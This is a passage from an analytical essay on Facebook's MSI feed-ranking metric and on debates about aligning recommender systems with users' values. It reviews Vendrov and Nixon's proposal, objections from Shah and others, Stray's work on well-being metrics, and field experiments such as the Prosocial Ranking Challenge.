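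But the last step takes 1 to 10% of what a doubling of effort would achieve, not 1 to 10% of the whole problem. If solving a tenth of the problem removed a tenth of the risk, the gain would be a hundred times larger. They also say they can imagine the true share being 0.1% or 90%, and Vendrov wrote, "I have very low confidence that these numbers mean anything." The problem would be large if their guesses were roughly right, but their arithmetic can't show how it ranks against other causes.

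### Research or incentives

Companies would presumably profit from making their users happier if they could do so easily, so Vendrov and Nixon also have to explain why companies had not already aligned their systems. They argue that the research is too hard and risky for any one company to fund, and that its benefits would be shared. They compare the research to AlexNet, a breakthrough in image recognition that Google did not invent or fund but quickly invested in once it worked. Their median guess was that 10 to 30 researchers, working for three to five years, could bring widespread adoption of aligned systems three years closer.

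A commenter objected that Facebook could already build a switch for turning off inflammatory political news but had no reason to, because advertising rewards a company for keeping people on the site. Vendrov answered that 99% of users never touch such switches, partly because they don't trust a filter not to hide a friend's post or an important story. He thought progress was limited more by research than by incentives, and cited Twitter's call for ways to measure the "health" of conversations and Facebook's decision to demote news. He predicted that if companies had a robust and well-validated metric of user value, most would start optimising for it "even at the cost of some short term growth/revenue".

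The Facebook decision he meant was almost certainly the January 2018 MSI change, so he was using MSI itself as evidence that companies would put users ahead of growth.

The later disclosures support him on one point, since Facebook kept the change even though people spent less time on the site. But in the August 2018 tests, the change did better on comments and daily use, which Facebook's staff worried about more than time spent. According to Stepanov, the company would not accept a fix that materially reduced MSI.

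A case from early 2021 is closer to what Vendrov had in mind. According to Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Facebook surveyed users and trained models to predict which posts they would call "bad for the world". The first model suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker one. Vendrov could fairly reply that a survey question is far from a well-validated metric. Even so, Facebook had a measure of something users valued and weakened its effect because using it reduced activity.

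In an interview published by Sentinel, a forecasting group, a guest named Ivan, probably Vendrov, seems to have moved towards the commenter's view. He said a language model could now simply ask people what they care about and what had made them happiest in the past month. "The technology is more than ready," he said, but as far as he could tell nobody had built a recommender that did this. If he is right about the technology, a lack of research no longer explains the delay.

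### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued in a comment that nobody knew whether there was a major problem with recommender systems. Vendrov and Nixon had written that these systems harm relationships, reduce cognitive capacity and radicalise people, and had linked to four sources. Shah noted that two were news articles and a third seemed to study what users believed about Facebook's algorithm. The fourth did link phones to reduced cognitive capacity, but Shah asked why recommender systems should be blamed when email could just as easily be the cause.

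Vendrov agreed. On 18 October 2021 he and Nixon added a note to the post saying that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", and that their main argument did not strongly depend on it. The Wall Street Journal had published its report on the MSI documents a month earlier. Those documents cover the quality of posts and the behaviour of publishers and political parties, but contain little on relationships or cognition, so they don't make the note out of date.

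The argument can hold without proof of harm, because the 1% figure compares today's feeds with better ones. Vendrov thought some changes, such as optimising for people's considered judgments in retrospect, would do good in almost any case. Shah replied that without a specific problem to fix, it is hard to know whether a change will help or hurt. For example, a system trained on too few considered judgments might recommend posts that encourage suicide. If people disapproved of their own idle fun, the system might remove it, and they might stop using the product. A plain-language search tool might mostly help people find evidence that their opponents are terrible. Shah also asked why altruists should expect to do better than a company's own staff, unless the company's incentives diverged from what was good.

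MSI supports Shah on the first point, because there was a reasonable case for the change but it left many users less satisfied with their feeds. It supports Vendrov and Nixon on the second, because the Stepanov memo is evidence of such a divergence.

Shah's other objection was that people who care about AGI should work on AGI directly. Many of the skills are the same, so personal fit would rarely favour recommender systems. Shah also expected little of the work on recommender systems to carry over to AGI, because the central difficulty with AGI is that it would act deliberately and plan in unfamiliar situations, which recommender systems don't do. Vendrov called this the real crux. He answered that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning and could carry out new and complex sequences of actions. Shah thought most such systems merely repeat what worked in the past.

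Vendrov was right that companies would use reinforcement learning to train recommenders. A reader of the Sentinel interview cited a paper on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, which uses a recommender trained this way to keep users coming back. That recommender may or may not plan in Shah's sense. The MSI ranker clearly didn't, because it considered only a user's next actions on a post.

### How anyone would measure alignment

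An engineer on Netflix's recommender commented on the post, "I genuinely don't know what this means." The engineer argued that people surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, so the system was already aligned in that basic sense, and without a measure nobody could tell whether it was improving. Asking users what they want doesn't settle the question, because they say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If recommending the documentaries made more people cancel, the engineer asked, would that mean they had truly wanted to cancel? Netflix earns money from subscriptions rather than viewing time, so in theory its interests match its customers' as long as people spend their money on what they want. Facebook can't use that defence, because its revenue comes from advertisers rather than users.

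Other commenters suggested checking whether people were better off because the system existed, or comparing survey answers with habits such as letting autoplay run. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) also draws on social science measurement techniques.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues built a working version of Bernstein and colleagues' proposal to write values into ranking, and tried it on X (formerly Twitter). They used a list of 19 basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. The language model GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each value. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software ranked posts by the weighted sum. This is the same arithmetic as MSI, but it uses expressed values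 instead of predicted actions, and users set the weights.

In the first experiment, 141 people compared X's ranking of their own feed with one ranked by a value they held strongly, and picked out the value-ranked feed in 76% of trials. Across 188 feeds that users had re-ranked with their own weights, the average rank correlation with X's order was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The low correlation alone doesn't show misalignment, since an alphabetical ranking would probably have scored about the same.

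A later study used a better baseline, posts from accounts that users had chosen to follow. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared those posts with the ones in the algorithmic "For You" feed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them, apparently because people often engage with what they disagree with.

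This partly answers the Netflix engineer, because it measures a gap between the feed and something users say they care about. But people don't always want to read posts that express their own values. Someone who values caring may want to know about cruelty to oppose it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues accept that personal values and feed preferences can differ.

Their method also bears on Vendrov and Nixon's expectation that work on recommenders would help with natural language understanding, and so with AGI. In this case, a general language model helped with recommenders instead, by making it possible to rank a feed by values.

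### Aligned with whom

A commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's post argued that the algorithms already did what their creators intended, which was to maximise engagement, and that the problem was therefore political. Suppose X's feed keeps people on the site and earns money by showing them posts they object to. On the commenter's view, the feed is aligned with its owner, whose motives were always public, though it could also be called misaligned with its users.

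Vendrov and Nixon originally defined alignment by the user's values. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray et al., 2021), which they co-wrote, uses a more general definition, under which a system is aligned if its behaviour matches the values of the "principal" on whose behalf it acts. This definition doesn't specify who the principal is. If the principal is Facebook, and its aim was to halt the decline in activity, MSI was a fairly good objective, judging by the 2018 tests.

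But that was not Facebook's only stated aim, and its commercial interest went beyond the activity it could count in 2018. Narayanan notes that bad press has hurt platforms' reputations, and that people may quit an app because of what they read about its effects on others. Experiments on users cannot trace such a loss to a ranking change. MSI may also have been a flawed proxy for Facebook's own long-run interests, though the documents contain much more about the conflict with users' well-being.

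### A failure of managers or of machines

One can also accept that MSI did harm but deny that the software was at fault. On this view, MSI is more like a factory whose owners know it pollutes than like a misaligned AI, because managers had read the warnings and could change the weights. When they cut the value of emoji reactions, or set "angry" to zero, the software used the new values. Much of the concern about advanced AI is that a system might resist such corrections, and the ranker did not.

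Narayanan thinks engineers have "very little" control over the effects of their algorithms. Around 2010, Facebook ranked posts with a formula called EdgeRank, and staff set the weight for each type of item, such as photos or text. Under MSI, a model learned most of these weights from users' behaviour, which left staff fewer settings to adjust. Small adjustments can also have disproportionate effects, so managers who can change any weight may still be unable to predict the result. In Narayanan's simulation of how a post spreads, making users 10% less likely to see it hardly changed its reach, but making them 20% less likely to see it cut its reach tenfold.

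This weakens the charge against the managers less than it seems to. According to Narayanan, the engineers "left themselves with so little control" because they believed the system should be neutral between kinds of content and that the algorithm could best determine what users wanted. Facebook also understood some of the effects, since weakening downstream MSI in early tests had already reduced the spread of false content.

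Another reply accepts that the failure was corporate but holds that it is still an alignment problem. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes aligning AI and institutions together. If a company can't give up a profitable metric after its own staff have documented the damage, its software will keep optimizing for that metric, however easy the software is to correct. Commenters on Vendrov and Nixon's post had made similar points. One suspected that the biggest obstacle was the principal–agent problem, in which people who act for others have their own interests, and therefore thought the task was harder than the post implied. Another feared that people who joined technology companies to improve the algorithms would end up following the existing incentives.

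This reply keeps MSI within the subject of AI alignment, but it weakens the original proposal. Vendrov and Nixon thought that about 100 more people working directly on the problem could solve a large part of it, perhaps all, within a few years. Those people might have given Facebook a better metric, but its managers would still have had to accept a lower MSI to use it.

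## Stray's well-being metrics and the field experiments on feed ranking

Vendrov and Nixon hoped that researchers would eventually give companies a better metric. Jonathan Stray, later their co-author, thought Facebook might already have adopted one. In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, Stray (2020) presented MSI as one of two cases in which a large platform had changed its objective to serve something like a well-being metric. Such a metric measures how people's lives or experiences are going, usually through surveys, rather than what they click. The other case was YouTube, which began using surveys of viewers' satisfaction around 2015. Stray's only evidence was public statements. He worked at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Facebook and Google help to fund, as the paper discloses.

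### The system Stray reconstructed

In December 2017 two Facebook researchers cited academic research on active use, such as commenting, and passive scrolling to make a case on a company blog that Zuckerberg repeated a month later. In January Zuckerberg made "meaningful social interactions" the goal for product teams, and Facebook told investors on a call that it would count the interactions that people "report to us as meaningful". For years it had asked a panel of thousands of people to name the most meaningful content they had seen, on Facebook or elsewhere. In *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a Partnership on AI blog post on the same research, Stray quotes Zuckerberg calling the panel's answers the "ground truth" that Facebook designed its systems to reach.

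Stray inferred a three-stage system from these statements. Panel members report which interactions were meaningful. A model learns to predict, from a user's past behaviour and a post's content, whether the post will lead to such an interaction. The News Feed then uses that prediction to rank posts. In this version, the model is trained to predict people's own judgments.

The system that newspapers disclosed in 2021 was different because it gave points to actions the software could log. Both accounts could be true if Facebook used the panel to decide how many points each action deserved, or to check the total afterwards. But the survey would then have influenced the ranking only through a short list of weights, so the ranker could not have used a panel member's answer to identify a particular argument as worthless.

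Stray also reported Facebook's estimate, from the investor call, that its changes had cut time spent on the site by roughly 5%, or 50 million hours a day. Stray inferred that the new objective had a real influence. But the fall came in the last quarter of 2017, before the News Feed announcement, and followed updates to video recommendations and other "quality changes". Facebook was evidently willing to lose some viewing time, but the figure doesn't show how strongly MSI shaped the News Feed.

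### The weaknesses he saw, and his procedure

Stray's paper also criticized Facebook, mainly for leaving no record of consulting the people the change was meant to help and for publishing no evaluation of the results. The link from MSI to well-being was theoretical, deduced from research on active and passive use.

Facebook had also aimed at the well-being of individuals. Stray argued that a community's well-being is more than the sum of its members', because choices that suit each person can leave everyone worse off, and a good average can hide harm in one city or group. He also doubted that more user controls would be enough, because even a feed that obeyed every user perfectly could have bad collective results. His approach can thus include the Polish voter who never opens Facebook, whom Vendrov and Nixon's definition left out.

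Stray proposed a procedure for companies that want to do better. The table compares its steps with what Facebook did, much of which he couldn't have known in 2020.

| Stray's step | Facebook and MSI |
|---|---|
| Identify the community and involve it | Surveyed users, but left no public record of asking them which metric to use |
| Choose a well-being metric | Chose a proxy, interactions, on the strength of earlier research |
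| Judge the responsible team by it | Did so |
| Build it into the algorithm, or use it to judge designs | Did both |
| Evaluate the effects on people and adjust | Ran surveys and changed some weights, but resisted changes that cost MSI |
| Be transparent throughout | Published neither the formula nor the results |

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which Stray co-wrote, uses the leaked documents to describe Facebook's own evaluation of the change. In 2018 the company surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had received the recent MSI changes with a group that had gone six months without them. It found no difference in general well-being. If half the respondents were in the group without the changes, a survey of that size could reliably detect a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so any direct effect on the average user was probably tiny.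 Zuckerberg had promoted the change as good for well-being, and the public learned of this result only through the leak.

Satisfaction hardly changed either. In one 2018 test, MSI ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. This could still be consistent with surveys from the same summer in which many users said their feeds had got worse. If publishers had begun to post angrier material, users kept on the old ranking would have seen it too, and satisfaction could have fallen equally in both groups.

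Stray expected people to game any metric, so he wanted companies to keep revising theirs. He thought this feasible because humans supervise commercial systems and "are free to change the objective function as needed". The Stepanov memo points to a problem in his procedure. Once a company judges its teams by a metric, the third step, they have a reason to resist any revision that lowers their results, which makes the fifth step, revising the metric, harder. Stray's safeguard is transparency, which would let outsiders press for the revision, but Facebook skipped that step.

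### How Stray's view changed

In July 2021, two months before the Wall Street Journal's report, Stray and colleagues still called MSI "an explicit proxy for well-being", while noting that Facebook had published no outcomes. A year later, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, with Stray as lead author, described long-term well-being as a major open problem. Designers had to work out how to define it for a given setting, measure it in a running product and optimise for results months or years away.

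By 2023 Stray was treating the rewards for comments and reshares as a cause of harm. In *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri (2023) cite Peretti's email and the complaints of European politicians as evidence that such rewards push even moderate publishers and politicians towards divisive posts. They recommend that, in sensitive contexts, platforms stop optimising for comments, shares or time spent, whereas the original case for MSI had treated commenting as a sign of healthy, active use. They also report that when Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts, visits fell by 0.18%, "angry" reactions fell by more than half, and bullying, inaccurate information and graphic content decreased.

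Stray still trusted surveys, however. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, he said that engagement is an ambiguous signal because a platform can't tell from a click what the person thought of the article afterwards. He proposed asking some users about particular posts and training a model to predict how others would answer, using the same technology that predicts clicks. In 2020, he had believed that MSI worked in a very similar way.

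Predicted answers are also a rough proxy. Stray and his co-authors on *What We Know* held a workshop with staff from several platforms. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Participants also found that answers shift with the wording of the question, and that users give nearly everything a 4 or 5 out of 5. Even so, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test in 2020 in which Facebook also used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to rank political posts.

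Such changes don't necessarily hurt a company much in the long run. When YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and then risen. Facebook once removed many of its quality corrections for a random group of users, who saw about 0.4% more posts than other users after a month but were less active after two years. Tests that decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, which is long enough to detect an early drop in engagement but not a later gain. Stray told Hendrix that the workshop's organisers gave special attention to cases where serving users well also benefited the company, so these examples may be more favourable than is typical.

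### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray's largest test of alternatives didn't need the platforms' cooperation. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recruited American users of Facebook, X and Reddit who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension that intercepted the first few dozen posts in a feed and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. The control group's posts also went through the server, with the same delay, but it left them unchanged.

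The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to the control group or to one of five rankings. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. Three of the rankings came from a competition, and the researchers chose the first two below themselves:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that software scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
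- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations about the two parties, such as a liberal figure taking a conservative position.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts on political and social issues with others that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value.
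- *Add News* inserted stories on topics that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets of varied politics.

The main results average all five rankings against the control group.

| Outcome | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Affective polarization, combined index | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap in warmth towards own and other party | −1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
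| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Reported experience on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Well-being | No detectable effect |

The 1.5-degree fall in polarization is small, though it would undo about two and a half years of the average rise in the United States. The statistical evidence is moderate. The index passed the usual 5% threshold, but it was one of ten primary outcomes, and one in twenty tests of an ineffective treatment will pass by chance. All five rankings had estimates in the same direction, which is encouraging, but they were compared with the same control group, so the estimates aren't independent. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

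Some of that fall may also not be an improvement. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Both changes narrow the gap, but a person who likes their own party less is not obviously better off. Stray had warned in his 2020 paper that a drop in measured polarization might only mean that minority voices had been silenced, though nothing suggests that happened here.

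Users reported worse experiences mainly under *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*, which both inserted posts from accounts they didn't follow. The questions covered whether users had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or that they considered bad for the world. *Add News* had the largest estimated effect on polarization, at 0.044 standard deviations, and also the largest decline in reported experience, at 0.068. A company would keep *Add News* if it judged rankings by their effect on polarization, but drop it if it judged them by reported experience.

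The well-being result matters most for Stray's original proposal. The survey asked how often people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives, and six months of altered feeds made no detectable difference to their answers. Facebook's survey of 100,000 people hadn't detected a difference either. General well-being responds too weakly for engineers to use it to choose between two rankings, even if it is the right goal. They need narrower measures, such as whether strangers are harassing teenagers, but these are also proxies.

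The paper's subtitle, which describes reducing polarization "without sacrificing engagement", fits X better than Facebook. Facebook users spent 22 fewer seconds a day on the site, and every ranking except *Diverse Approval* appeared to reduce their time there. The loss was small, but Facebook's managers had been wary of small losses before. The researchers conclude that some platforms can still benefit society without losing business. X apparently could, but Facebook may have less room to do so.

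### Experiments that found little, and one that found more

Earlier experiments gave reason to doubt that changing a feed would affect polarization. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta removed reshared posts from some users' feeds, showed others fewer posts from like-minded sources, and gave others a chronological feed. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes.

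The experiment that removed reshares is the most relevant to MSI, because MSI had rewarded reshares and Facebook's integrity team had tried to repair it by limiting them. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri note that users saw less from untrustworthy sources and clicked less on partisan publishers, but their attitudes stayed the same. This is evidence against the simplest story about MSI, that extra reshares polarized the people who read them, at least over a few months. But Facebook cut the weight of reshares the same year as the experiment, and the experiment left the rewards for comments in place.

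The chronological feed is a poor stand-in for a feed without MSI, because it also removed Facebook's quality corrections. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that under the chronological feed, time spent on Facebook fell by 20% and the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70%.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did find an effect, using the browser-extension method that the Challenge later adopted. Their ten-day experiment on X had 1,256 participants. Polarization fell by about 2 degrees among those whose feeds ranked polarizing posts lower. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. They found mixed effects on engagement and political opinions and no effect on affective polarization.

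The experiments that reduced polarization selected posts by their content. Removing a whole type of post, or the ranking itself, did not reduce polarization. In the Challenge, the ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones had a statistically significant effect, and the one that only promoted constructive posts did not. The difference between the two was not significant, however. Some of the earlier studies may also have missed an effect as small as 0.03 standard deviations.

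### The part that user experiments miss

None of these outside experiments randomised the MSI weights. Facebook's own 2018 tests did compare MSI ranking with what came before, but only for individual users. To see what such tests leave out, let $A(r,s)$ be people's average attitude when the ranking is $r$ and publishers and parties supply the posts $s$. If a new ranking $r'$ leads them to supply different posts $s'$, the full effect is

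$$A(r',s')-A(r,s)=\big[A(r',s)-A(r,s)\big]+\big[A(r',s')-A(r',s)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of showing people a different selection from the same posts, and the second is the effect of changing what gets written. The Challenge measured only the first, because no party changes its posts when a few thousand people install a browser extension. Facebook's test had a similar gap, since the held-back users were also reading what publishers had begun to write for the new ranking.

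If MSI did most of its harm by leading parties and publishers to post more attacks, every one of these experiments could have found almost nothing. Their results are fairly reassuring about the direct effect of ranking on users, but they don't show how ranking changes what creators post. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its phone app, which their extension couldn't reach. They also expect creators to write more constructive posts if a whole platform rewarded them, which would add to the benefit. The European parties' accounts make that response plausible, but nobody has tested it, and publishers might learn to imitate a constructive tone as readily as they learned to provoke comments.

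Measuring the second bracket would require changing the ranking for a whole country and comparing it with similar countries where the ranking stayed the same. In 2020 Stray pointed to a more modest design that compares users with non-users before and after a change. An engineering standard recommended it, but he knew of no published example. The later finding that MSI contributed to polarization in Italy and the United States is based on roughly that comparison. The design would still miss any harm that reached users and non-users equally, such as nastier campaigning.
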